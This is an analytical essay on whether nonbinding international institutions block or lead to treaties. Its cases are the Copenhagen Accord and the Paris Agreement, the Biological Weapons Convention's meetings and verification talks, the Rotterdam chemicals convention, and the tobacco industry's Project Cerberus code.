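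Dimitrov joined the EU's climate delegation that year, so this account is unusually direct evidence of the face-saving motive, though it comes from only one witness. Governments had decided how to present the result weeks before the conference opened, so tired leaders did not just improvise the weak text on the last night.

The treaty's poor prospects were less of a secret than Dimitrov's account implies. *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law, notes that months of slow progress had already made a full legal agreement look unrealistic. Time magazine recalled that hopes were "already dim" beforehand, partly because the United States had failed to pass its own climate law. Outsiders could see that a treaty was unlikely, but they would have found it much harder to see that the delegations were planning to fake success.

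The Barcelona plan probably did not prevent a treaty that December. The United States insisted that any new agreement put legal commitments on developing countries as well as rich ones, and China's position was fundamentally different, according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center. The large developing countries wanted rich countries to accept a second round of Kyoto targets while refusing to take on any themselves. Bodansky also doubted that the US Senate would consent to any new climate treaty. Any harm from the planned text would therefore have come from making a treaty less likely in later years.

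### Two and a half pages

Negotiators brought nearly 200 pages of draft text to Copenhagen. On the last day, the leaders of about 25 countries set it aside and wrote two and a half pages of their own. The group included both Saudi Arabia and small island states such as the Maldives and Grenada. The breakthrough came in a smaller meeting of the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and the text was ready by 11 p.m. on 18 December, according to *Copenhagen and the Consequences*.

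Leaders announced the accord at press conferences before the full conference had considered it. The other delegations had only minutes to decide whether to adopt it, and many developing countries were already complaining that the hosts had shut them out. Adoption required consensus, and six states refused. Bodansky names Sudan, Venezuela and Bolivia as the leaders of the opposition, although Sudan had been in the room where the text was written. The conference therefore only agreed to "take note" of the accord, in a one-sentence decision that opens UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009). Some governments then argued that the UN climate secretariat should not even list countries' pledges on its website.

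The accord set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, but it had no global emissions target for 2050 and no date by which emissions should peak. As The New York Review of Books noted at the time, it ended with two blank appendices, one for developed countries and one for developing countries, which governments were to fill in by the end of January 2010. Each developed country would choose its own target, base year and accounting rules, and developing countries had even more latitude. The governments that signed up did not all agree on what they had joined. According to a footnote in the UNFCCC record, some had sent letters with their own understanding of "the nature of the Accord".

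*Copenhagen a Step Backwards -- Toward Reality*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called the result "nearly empty". That is fair for emissions, but the provisions on money and checking had a little more substance. Developed countries promised an amount "approaching" $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020, and developing countries accepted some international review of their actions. But the promise of money was collective, so no single country owed any particular sum.

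### Who welcomed the accord and who put up with it

Dimitrov reports that Saudi Arabia and some industry lobbyists welcomed the text, while the EU and most island states accepted it reluctantly. An agreement without binding targets was a good result in itself for a government that wanted none. The EU had wanted Kyoto's system extended to the other large economies. By the last night its only choice was between the accord and nothing, and the accord at least contained a temperature goal and some money.

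The American position fits neither description. *Making the Paris Agreement* (Allan, Roger and colleagues, 2023) describes how the United States pushed for national pledges before Copenhagen. Afterwards it campaigned for the accord and threatened to withdraw aid from countries that did not submit a pledge, according to diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published. A government that only wanted a decoy would have had little reason to press other countries for pledges, although the campaign could also be seen as an effort to replace Kyoto-style targets with something weaker. The United States seems to have wanted a system that it could join and that would include China and India.

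The accord is therefore best described as a face-saving institution that a few treaty opponents were happy to have. The evidence that it was a decoy is weaker than in the forest case, where the United States had proposed the powerless body as an alternative to a treaty. Saudi Arabia's satisfaction with the accord does not show that it had planned this outcome.

The accord failed as a way of saving face. Disillusioned participants and commentators called the city "Nopenhagen", and Time compared the summit to a funeral. Hardly anyone mistook the accord for progress, so it could do little to take pressure off governments. The European delegation that had argued in Barcelona for open failure got something close to it by accident.

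### From the accord to the Paris Agreement

In December 2010 the next climate conference, in Cancún, brought the accord into the official UN process over Bolivia's objection. The Cancún decisions expanded the accord from a few pages to about thirty, recorded countries' pledges in official UN documents, added detail on how to review them and created a Green Climate Fund to channel some of the promised money. By March 2011 more than 80 countries had made pledges, including all the major economies.

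Negotiations on a new agreement began after the 2011 conference in Durban. In Warsaw in 2013, governments invited one another to prepare "intended nationally determined contributions", a cautious term for pledges. These were due well before the 2015 Paris conference, and by the first quarter of that year for "those ready to do so", according to the American policy institute C2ES (2014). Governments adopted the Paris Agreement, a treaty, in December 2015.

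Dimitrov attributes this good outcome to the six objectors. Had the conference adopted the accord, governments could have presented it as the result of the whole negotiation, and treaty talks might have ended there. On this reading, Copenhagen was a "fortunate failure" because it left the job visibly unfinished. At the time, *Inside Copenhagen* (Dimitrov 2010) called the failure worse than the worst-case scenario and the UN process "damaged", and looked to regional, national and local policies instead. Dimitrov's more favourable assessment came after Paris and owes a good deal to hindsight.

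The documents from Copenhagen also count against Dimitrov's claim. The accord's preamble endorses further work by the UN negotiating groups, and UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its fifteenth session* lists the conference's separate decision on the main group just before the accord. Adopting the accord would therefore not have closed the talks, at least on paper. Governments later adopted most of its content in Cancún and still opened treaty negotiations the following year. This is about as close to a test of Dimitrov's claim as history is likely to offer, and the result counts against it. The test is imperfect, because the Cancún text was fuller than the accord and governments had by then had a year of bad publicity.

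Allan and colleagues give the accord a more constructive role. They trace how the options for a new treaty narrowed between 2007 and 2014, until Paris "could only be bottom-up", meaning that countries would set their own targets. *Living Mitigation Plans* (2016) likewise treats Paris as completing a shift to pledges that leaders had envisioned in Copenhagen. It notes that about 150 more countries submitted pledges for Paris than had emission commitments under Kyoto. Bodansky had already suggested in 2011 that if countries' first experience with pledges went well, they might later put the same system into a binding agreement. On this reading, the accord was a first-step institution, regardless of what its makers had wanted from it.

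The comparison below follows the one that Allan and colleagues draw.

| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Copenhagen Accord (2009) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes commitments | Developed countries | A wide group of countries | Nearly all countries |
| Who sets them | Governments, by negotiation | Each country for itself | Each country for itself, with regular updates |
| Legal form | Binding | Nonbinding | A treaty with binding and nonbinding parts |
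| Built-in way to tighten commitments | Yes | No | Yes |

The Paris Agreement might have looked much the same without the accord. Negotiators were already discussing "pledge and review" in the early 1990s, and the 1992 convention contains a version of it. The United States was pressing for pledges before the Copenhagen conference. The accord probably added the personal agreement of the American, Chinese and Indian leaders to put their countries' plans on an international list, and some practice in doing so.

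The embarrassment may also have helped. Allan and colleagues found that governments went to Paris anxious to avoid blame for another public failure. But Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who chaired the Paris conference, told them that "the real risk was not complete failure, but a minimal agreement." Fear of failure, which had also produced the Barcelona plan, makes governments more willing to sign something but can make them less particular about what they sign.

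So an empty text does not have to block a treaty, but the Copenhagen accord could still have led to a weaker one, since the Paris Agreement has no negotiated emissions targets. Bodansky argues that a Kyoto-style treaty would not have done better. If countries had been holding back until others made legal commitments, he reasons, they would have offered deeper cuts as part of a binding deal. There was little sign of this except from the EU, which offered to raise its cut from 20 to 30 per cent.

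### Is the Paris Agreement itself empty?

The argument that Paris is largely empty starts from the fact that governments choose their own targets and break no rule of the agreement if they miss them. Allan and colleagues identify two central legal duties, to submit a pledge (due every five years) and a national report (due every two). Each new pledge should be more ambitious than the last, and a "global stocktake" assesses collective progress in between, but the pledges' contents are largely unregulated.

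People who argue about whether the Paris Agreement is "binding" often mean different things by the word. *Towards a Workable and Effective Climate Regime*, written shortly before the conference, distinguishes an agreement's legal form from whether each provision creates an obligation, is precise enough to constrain anyone, can be applied by courts, and can be enforced. Paris is a treaty, and its duties to pledge and report are obligations. It is much weaker on precision and enforcement, because a government can meet its duty with a modest pledge.

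Dimitrov left the question open, partly because the Paris Agreement requires governments to write climate plans and strengthen them. Governments now have a track record on that obligation.

Many parties to the Paris Agreement treat their main legal duty, submitting new targets, casually. Only 60 of 193 parties, producing about 63 per cent of global emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the deadline of 30 September 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. A year later around two thirds of all countries had submitted new pledges, according to a UN Environment Programme summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is a poor record, but still well above that of the UN Forum on Forests, where less than a quarter of members sent in their voluntary reports, though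 climate change gets far more attention than forests do.

The effect on emissions is harder to judge. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of UNEP's latest annual assessment. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reported that UNEP credits Paris with a key role in lowering projections of future warming. But solar and wind power have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and nobody can say with confidence how much of that would have happened without the treaty.

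The pledges don't add much to what governments are already doing. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century and the pledges to about 2.6°C, according to UNEP figures in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035 if carried out in full, but returning to 1.5°C by 2100 with the smallest possible overshoot would take a cut of 45 per cent. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle", and that the American withdrawal from Paris would cancel out about 0.1°C of progress.

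All this makes Paris a weak treaty but not an empty institution, because it creates legal duties that most governments eventually perform, and its members can use their annual conferences to adopt further policy when they agree, though they often don't. At the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, governments faced much the same choice as in Barcelona, between a weak text and open failure. The Turkish and Australian chairs proposed an "Antalya pact" without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. This time the EU preferred open failure, and it rejected the pact in the final hours along with the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

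Other governments saw that as reckless. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its shortcomings, and they blame its collapse on the EU's threat to walk out. Rejecting a text was also safer than in 2009, because the Paris duties stayed in force and the conference still adopted decisions on adaptation and other subjects, though it failed to agree on guidance for future pledges. The collapse has strengthened calls to reform the consensus rule, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), but governments in Antalya also failed to agree on how to make decisions.

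## Annual meetings in place of inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention

Like the climate talks, the talks on biological weapons build on an existing treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. But it has no inspectors and no other formal way to check whether its members comply, and until 2006 it had no staff of its own. Since the 1990s, supporters have therefore wanted a binding rule that requires states to declare facilities and let outsiders visit them. Such a rule is demanding in biology because a laboratory that can develop a vaccine can often develop a weapon too.

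### The draft protocol of 2001

Members spent the 1990s trying to fill this gap. Government experts studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, which began drafting a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 its working text ran to 343 pages, much of it in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, condensed it into a 218-page compromise. It would have required states to declare certain facilities and allowed inspectors to visit some of them.

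On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the compromise and said that no amendment could save it. In a speech published as Mahley (2001), *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, the chief US negotiator argued mainly that inspections suit chemistry better than biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so inspectors can list the plants and visit them all regularly. Almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. States would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection, and most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat.

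Mahley also argued that visits could expose trade secrets and American biodefence work, and doubted that the United States would ever join a protocol on these terms. The two main complaints, that inspections would find too little and reveal too much, can both be true, because honest firms would risk their trade secrets at declared sites while a secret programme carried on somewhere else. It is harder to conclude that no version could be worth having, since inspections might be useful even if they only forced a cheating government to keep its weapons work away from its best-known laboratories.

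Experts were divided. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told a congressional panel that month that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would make the country safer, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), a State Department record of the hearing. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision a "huge mistake". But a year later, a group of experts from American drug and biotechnology companies agreed with the rejection, though they called the government's own proposals "tepid", so the technical objections were more than an official pretext.

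Other states besides the United States were obstacles too. In May 2001 China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had jointly opposed replacing the old bracketed text with Tóth's. The British disarmament scholar Nicholas Sims (2003), in *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in The Doldrums*, writes that these states could later hide their lack of enthusiasm for the protocol by joining the outrage at the United States. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported from Geneva that some diplomats suspected other delegations of endorsing the text to "score cheap points" because they expected the Americans to block it. At least one delegation wanted members to dissolve their export-control groups once the protocol was in force, which Western governments were not going to accept.

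So governments might well have failed to agree in 2001 even if the United States had been willing. But the protocol was far closer to becoming a treaty than anything the forest negotiators had, because a complete draft existed and about 50 states, including the EU's members, firmly wanted verification.

### From open refusal to annual meetings

The convention's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the fifth was due to end on 7 December 2001. Less than two hours before the close, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding annual meetings in a new body instead. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that no other country wanted to end the mandate. European officials called the timing sabotage. American officials replied that disputes over cheating and technology transfer had already doomed the conference, and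 that the EU was using the proposal as an excuse. To avoid outright failure, the delegates adjourned for a year.

If events had ended there, the meetings would be a near-perfect example of a decoy, because a treaty opponent had offered meetings without powers in exchange for an end to treaty talks. The United States had similarly preferred a forum to a forest convention the year before.

But by September 2002 the United States no longer wanted the meetings either. It told its allies that members should not meet again until 2006, and at first suggested that the resumed conference should last ten minutes. *U.S. Attempts to Sink BWC Review Conference* (Boyd 2002) reports that if others raised anything beyond the date of the next conference, the United States would publicly name the countries it suspected of secret weapons programmes. American officials preferred smaller forums such as the Australia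 Group, in which 33 countries coordinated their export controls, because suspected violators could not obstruct the work there. Since the United States tried to stop the meetings, it is unlikely to have needed them as a decoy.

Tóth saved the meetings by consulting governments for months and presenting a one-page decision when the conference resumed on 11 November. The United States reportedly insisted that nobody change a word, and members adopted the decision unchanged three days later. Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?*, concludes that they agreed mainly because no delegation wanted to be blamed for a conference that produced nothing. The same fear influenced the Copenhagen accord more than any plan to block a treaty did.

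Under the decision, recorded in the Fifth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (2002), members would meet for a week each year from 2003 to 2005 "to discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action on" five topics: national laws against biological weapons, the security of dangerous microbes, responses to suspected attacks, disease surveillance, and codes of conduct for scientists. Experts would spend two weeks preparing for each meeting and write "factual reports". Members would reach any conclusions by consensus, and the next review conference would "decide on any further action".

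The decision does not mention verification, compliance or binding rules. Sims notes that all five topics came from a list President George W. Bush had issued a year earlier, and that the United States was "protected absolutely" against votes and against negotiating any binding text. The programme also left out aid for peaceful biology, which many developing countries cared about more than inspections. Members dropped most of a political declaration they had nearly finished in 2001.

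The meetings were therefore close to an empty institution, although they belonged to a treaty that contained a real ban. Treaty supporters kept only the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which remained in force but unused.

### Who gained from the meetings

A decoy is useful to a government that wants to avoid openly refusing something, but the United States had publicly rejected inspections and explained why sixteen months before members agreed to the meetings. *BWC Review Conference Meets, Avoids Verification Issues* (Boyd, 2002) reports that an American official said again that November that the administration considered the convention "inherently unverifiable". Few people who followed the subject could have mistaken three weeks of talks a year for an inspection system. The Arms Control Association (2002), an American advocacy group, called the plan "useful but insufficient" on the day members adopted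 it.

The meetings could have helped to close the question of verification without deceiving anyone. They kept diplomats busy with other subjects and made it easier for the United States to say that it still supported the convention. They were even more convenient for governments that disliked the protocol but had never said so, since the Americans had taken the blame. But those governments did not design the meetings. Iran was among the countries that Tóth's supporters had to persuade, and the non-aligned states as a group said they were "disappointed".

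Tóth and most of the Western allies seem to have simply wanted to keep the convention going until American policy changed. Sims, who is otherwise scathing about the result, thinks the meetings mattered most because they kept the United States inside a multilateral process. This motive fits the record better than the decoy account, because the states that pressed for meetings in the autumn of 2002 wanted more than meetings.

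Those states may have given in too easily. The conference's rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and Sims argues that members could have outvoted the United States but never seriously considered it. A vote might have kept verification on the agenda, but it could not have made the United States accept inspectors. It might also have made the American delegation walk out, which some Western delegates thought it was ready to do anyway. Members then accepted a consensus rule for the new meetings, which gave every other government a veto too.

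### Two decades of meetings

The 2002 programme was supposed to last three years, but members kept renewing it. The plan for 2012 to 2015 "followed very closely the outline" of the one before, according to UN Geneva (2011), and under the plan for 2018 to 2020 members were still to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action". Members scheduled 161 days of meetings under these programmes, judging by figures from the BWPP (2017), a network of campaign groups that monitors the convention. By 2018, according to the convention's Implementation Support Unit, the topics had broadened to include "possible additional legal measures", which were closer to the subject that members had excluded in 2002.

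The annual meetings had modest results. At the first, in 2003, governments compared their national laws on biological weapons but avoided specific recommendations, according to *BWC States-Parties Meeting Yields Little* (2003) in Arms Control Today. The comparisons may have helped some countries write better laws, but it is hard to credit the meetings with much, because the bioterrorist attacks of 2001 had already given governments reason to act.

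The Implementation Support Unit is the most solid addition to the convention since 2002. The 2006 review conference created it with three full-time staff, and members added a fourth post for 2023 to 2027. Its staff organise meetings, run databases and help governments with their paperwork, but they have no authority to inspect anything.

Members also exchange confidence-building reports, in which governments volunteer information relevant to the convention. These reports predate the annual meetings, and Chevrier already called participation disappointing in 2002. Participation has evidently not improved enough, because the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still describes complete reporting as an "ultimate objective" and would encourage governments that struggle with the forms to submit partial ones. It also says the reports "should not substitute for verification",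 so some negotiators evidently worry that voluntary transparency could become a reason to do without inspections.

None of this provides a way to check whether a government is making biological weapons. But the annual meetings probably did not keep members from creating one. Without them, members would next have met in 2006, with the same American administration in office and the same disputes about export controls. A more plausible criticism is that the meetings made members comfortable leaving verification alone for years afterwards. There is little direct evidence for this, and any such effect is hard to separate from that of the American refusal.

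### The working group created in 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the ninth review conference set up a working group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". Its seven topics include "compliance and verification". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". The decision also preserves the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate by stating that the new group does not replace it.

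The subject returned after two decades, which is evidence against the idea that the annual meetings had closed it for good. Its return also suggests that continuing a weak process has some value, although a review conference would have taken place in 2022 even without the meetings.

The working group has not been negotiating an inspection system. In the October 2025 draft, its chair proposed that members set up another group, which would "develop with a view to establishing" verification measures. The phrase resembles the clause that put off a forest treaty in 2000, but leaves fewer steps between discussion and a result. The new group would consider site visits, mandatory declarations, investigations of suspected violations and a possible permanent organisation. Governments could also test inspection methods with companies and report what they learned. The group's report would go to the review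 conference expected in 2032, 31 years after the United States rejected the protocol.

Negotiators have agreed on most of the report's wording. They had settled about half of it by the end of the December 2025 session, according to CBW Events (2025), whose author, Richard Guthrie, writes daily accounts of the meetings for campaign groups. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of it, including almost all the paragraphs on what the verification group would discuss, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). That figure measures the amount of text and not how difficult the rest is, so it is a poor guide to how close they are to agreement. Governments can also withdraw from everything they have accepted if the whole report fails.

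One remaining dispute is whether verification has to be binding. In February 2026 some governments wanted every measure to be legally binding, while others saw merit in a mix of binding and voluntary measures, according to *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), also by CBW Events. A government may demand only binding measures because it wants strict inspections, or because it expects the demand to prevent any inspections. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

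Negotiators also disagree about how much future bodies should depend on consensus and about controls on exports of biological technology. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie's account of the August talks, reports that Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. The chair opened the session by warning that governments were falling behind the science, and cited reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not found in nature.

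Opposition in these talks is harder to identify than it was in 2001. At the December 2025 session, one delegation used up a lot of time. It may have wanted a better report, or it may have been trying to make the session run out of time without openly blocking consensus. "Sitting in the room, it is hard to tell the difference," wrote Guthrie, an experienced observer. It is even harder for anyone who has only the official documents.

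The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Bencini warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", because governments would not repeat four years of work. A few delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum might work better, and Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it could cover investigations of suspected attacks but would not give anyone a right to inspect a laboratory before an attack.

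## Two voluntary codes that were followed by treaties: hazardous chemicals and tobacco

Voluntary arrangements do not always prevent binding ones. In the forest, climate and weapons talks, supporters of a binding rule at first got something weaker or nothing at all, but governments have adopted treaties on other subjects that voluntary codes already covered. Two UN agencies wrote codes on hazardous chemicals in the 1980s, and governments later turned the central part of them into law. In 2001 three tobacco companies announced an advertising code that they hoped would take the place of a treaty, and governments adopted the treaty anyway.

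### How prior informed consent works

Chemical production and trade grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, and some governments began to ban or restrict the most dangerous chemicals. Manufacturers could often still export chemicals they could no longer sell at home, including to countries without the means to assess the risks. The political scientist Peter Hough traces the first international code to the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India.

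FAO adopted its code on the distribution and use of pesticides in 1985. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed in 1987 with the London Guidelines, meant mainly to help countries manage industrial chemicals. Both were voluntary and encouraged governments to share information. A health ministry might learn that another country had banned a pesticide, but had no agreed way to refuse a shipment of it.

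In 1989 the two agencies added a procedure for this, called prior informed consent. Under it, nobody should export a listed chemical to a country until its government knows about the risks and has agreed to the import. The details have changed since then, but in outline, governments first ban or severely restrict a chemical for health or environmental reasons, and experts review the evidence and recommend whether to list it. The secretariat then sends every participating country a short document on the chemical's hazards, the reasons for the bans and the possible alternatives. Each country replies that it will accept imports, refuse them, or accept them on conditions. Every six months the secretariat circulates the replies, along with the names of countries that have failed to answer. Exporting countries are supposed to stop any shipment that the importing country has refused.

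Under the voluntary version, that last step depended on the exporting country's goodwill. The rest of the procedure worked without legal force. FAO and UNEP began running it as a joint programme in 1992, and their expert group met eight times before the treaty. The group agreed on 27 entries for the list: 17 pesticides, five especially hazardous pesticide formulations and five industrial chemicals.

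The voluntary system was therefore never an empty institution. Nobody could enforce it, but it had and used experts, a list and a routine for getting decisions from governments. The chemicals case is evidence about nonbinding instruments that perform some functions, and we can't learn much from it about bodies that are unable to perform any.

### From the voluntary procedure to the Rotterdam Convention

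The push for a binding rule came from the 1992 Earth Summit, whose nonbinding plan, Agenda 21, called for a legally binding version of the consent procedure by 2000. In November 1994, FAO's governing council told its staff to prepare a draft, and UNEP's council authorised negotiations the following May. Talks began in March 1996 and ended two years later. Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998, well before the deadline, as its secretariat notes in its history of the talks.

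The chemicals treaty was probably easier to agree on than a forest convention, with or without a voluntary phase. Tropical countries had resisted a forest convention at the same summit to keep control of their own land, whereas the consent procedure gave importing countries more control over what crossed their borders. Exporting countries lost only the sales that an importing government had refused.

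The voluntary phase still saved the negotiators a lot of work. They put all 27 entries from the voluntary list into the treaty, so they did not have to argue about each chemical again. They also had several years of experience with the forms, the expert reviews and the countries that never answered. The treaty required every member to name a national authority to handle the paperwork, and by the time it took effect, more than 170 countries had named about 265 authorities. That count includes the years after 1998, so some of those countries may have acted because a treaty was coming.

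It is less clear whether the voluntary years persuaded the chemical industry to accept a treaty. Before the procedure became law, companies could see how it worked and that it left them free to sell to any country that agreed. They would therefore have had less reason to fight a treaty than to fight a proposed export ban. But this is an inference from the procedure's design, and it doesn't show that the voluntary phase changed their minds.

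Voluntary practice also continued after governments adopted the treaty, which took effect only in February 2004, once 50 of them had ratified it. Meanwhile, governments adapted the old procedure to match the treaty, kept running it and identified 15 more chemicals for it. The voluntary procedure ended on 24 February 2006, according to the Rotterdam Convention website. It gave importing countries some protection during the five and a half years before the treaty took effect. That is a long wait, and having a working voluntary system could have made ratification less urgent, but many treaties take as long without one.

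Most of this history comes from FAO and the convention's secretariat, which have an interest in presenting it as orderly progress. Their dates and lists are easy to check, but they can't establish what governments would have done without the codes. Thirteen years passed between the pesticide code and the treaty, and the outrage over Bhopal might have produced a binding agreement sooner if governments had not had a code to point to. But governments called for a binding instrument only three years after the consent procedure began, in the same year that the joint programme started, so any complacency the voluntary system caused did not last long.

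### How strong the chemicals treaty is

The Rotterdam Convention mainly requires countries to make an informed decision about whether to import the chemicals it lists. It bans none of them, so a country can still import a listed pesticide. FAO stresses that listing a chemical is not a recommendation to ban or severely restrict it. An ordinary chemical qualifies for listing only if at least two members from different regions have banned or severely restricted it. Pesticide formulations that cause harm under the conditions of use in poorer countries can qualify by a separate route.

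The most common criticism of the treaty is that members can add chemicals to its list only by consensus. A handful of governments have used this rule since 2006 to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list, although the treaty's own expert committee recommended adding it. A few exporting countries can therefore prevent importers from receiving even a formal warning and a chance to refuse the chemical. A treaty can evidently have the same weakness that treaty supporters criticize in nonbinding bodies.

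Still, turning the voluntary code into a treaty added duties. Exporting members must now ensure that shipments comply with the importing country's decision. A government that has banned a chemical at home must also notify each importing member before the first export of every year, even if the chemical is not on the common list. Exporters must label these products and include safety information.

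The voluntary phase may have limited the treaty's aims. By 1996 negotiators had a working consent procedure and a mandate to make it binding, so they had little reason to discuss banning production. But the modest code and treaty did not prevent governments from soon negotiating a stronger treaty, the Stockholm Convention, which was adopted in 2001 and aims to eliminate or restrict a group of long-lasting toxic chemicals. Eight of its first 12 chemicals were also subject to the Rotterdam procedure.

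### Project Cerberus, 1999 to 2001

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, began work on the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 1998. Formal negotiations opened in October 2000, and the treaty was likely to include enforceable limits on advertising. According to *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012), tobacco companies were alarmed from the beginning and saw the treaty as an "unprecedented challenge to the tobacco industry's freedom to continue doing business". Weishaar and colleagues identified 1,366 relevant company documents that US lawsuits had made public, and based their account mainly on those of British American Tobacco (BAT) and Philip Morris.

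Tobacco companies responded to the treaty in several ways, including by offering to regulate themselves. According to Weishaar and colleagues, the companies hoped that voluntary measures would improve their image, get them into meetings with officials and help them avoid binding law. They also worked together on a global code to prevent youth smoking, which they intended as an alternative to the treaty. This is far better evidence of intention than we have for the UN Forum on Forests.

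Between 1999 and 2001, BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco worked on a plan they called Project Cerberus. They wanted a worldwide voluntary code focused on youth smoking, with an independent body to audit whether companies followed it. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz reconstructed the plan in their 2008 study *Project Cerberus*. Hammond had campaigned against the code in 2001 and so was not neutral, but the study's main evidence is the companies' own papers.

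The companies announced their International Tobacco Product Marketing Standards in September 2001 without the independent audit body, which left nobody outside the industry to check whether a company kept its promises. The code was therefore less like the institution they had originally planned and more like a joint announcement of rules.

On paper, the standards were fairly broad. The companies promised to stop television, radio and internet advertising, sponsorship of sporting events and celebrity endorsements, according to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *WHO attacks tobacco sponsorship of sports*. The three companies had more than two fifths of the world market, and four smaller ones were reportedly joining them, according to BBC News' *Tobacco firms plan advertising limits* (2001). The companies also said they would work to have their standards written into law in countries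 with weaker rules.

Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American advocacy group, set out the gaps in the standards in *Campaign Joins World Health Organization in Exposing Tobacco Industry's 'International Marketing Standards'* (2001). The companies would stop advertising in publications if more than 25 per cent of readers were young, but several of them had already adopted a limit of 15 per cent in the United States. The standards did not cover discounts, giveaways, advertising in shops or payments to retailers for shelf space, which were among the industry's largest marketing costs. Myers also called the television rules a "stunning reversal" of bans that companies had long accepted. This seems to conflict with news reports that television advertising would end altogether, so the text probably included exceptions that journalists missed.

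### Why the tobacco standards failed

WHO had started work on the treaty a year before the companies began Project Cerberus, and governments had been negotiating formally for almost a year when the companies' standards appeared. Governments could therefore compare the standards with the measures already under discussion, and many could also compare them with their own laws, which were often stricter. Thailand, for example, already banned all cigarette advertising. A government with stricter laws gained nothing from the standards and had some reason to worry that companies would use them to argue for looser rules.

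The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had been the first to adopt voluntary codes on tobacco advertising and had found them inadequate, according to WHO's *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* (2001). Canada, Australia, South Africa and Thailand were among the countries that had since replaced voluntary agreements with legal bans. In the same release, a World Bank official told governments that bans and price increases measurably reduced smoking, whereas voluntary codes had failed. Negotiators on forests had no comparable record of countries trying voluntary rules and dropping them.

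Critics exposed the tobacco companies' planned marketing standards unusually early. The trade magazine Advertising Age had got hold of the story, so Myers was able to call the standards a "shameless sham" in *Tobacco Companies' 'International Marketing Standards' Represent Another Cynical Effort* (2001) on 15 August, almost four weeks before the launch. When the companies announced the standards, BBC News described them as an attempt to pre-empt WHO. Saloojee and Hammond's report *Fatal Deception* urged governments to reject the industry's offer and put scientifically sound measures into the treaty instead.

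WHO's own staff also criticised the new initiative. On 1 November, weeks before the third round of talks, they warned governments that it was "neither new nor effective". They quoted analysts at the investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston, who thought that the companies "could be trying to counter" WHO's proposals. The analysts hedged, but their view is useful evidence because they wrote for investors and had no obvious stake in the treaty. On 22 November, as negotiators gathered in Geneva, WHO launched a campaign against tobacco sponsorship with the governing bodies of football, motor racing and the Olympics. This undercut the companies' offer on sport, because football's World Cup and the Olympics had been tobacco-free since the late 1980s and motor racing's federation already planned a ban from the end of the 2006 season.

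WHO ran the tobacco talks, wanted them to succeed, and had a press office and an outspoken director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland. The forest treaty never had such an organisation behind it. The main tobacco campaigners also wanted the same treaty as the secretariat, unlike many of the groups that followed the forest talks.

The tobacco companies also had very little credibility. In May 2001, less than four months before the launch, the World Health Assembly's *Transparency in tobacco control process* (2001) noted expert findings that the industry had for years set out to subvert governments and WHO. The Assembly consists of WHO's member states, so the governments the companies hoped to persuade had just formally warned one another about them. American companies had promised in a 1998 legal settlement not to aim their marketing at young people, and the industry's marketing spending rose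 by 22.3 per cent the next year, to a record $8.24 billion. Myers used those figures to argue that nobody should trust a new promise, although higher spending does not by itself prove that the companies broke the 1998 promise.

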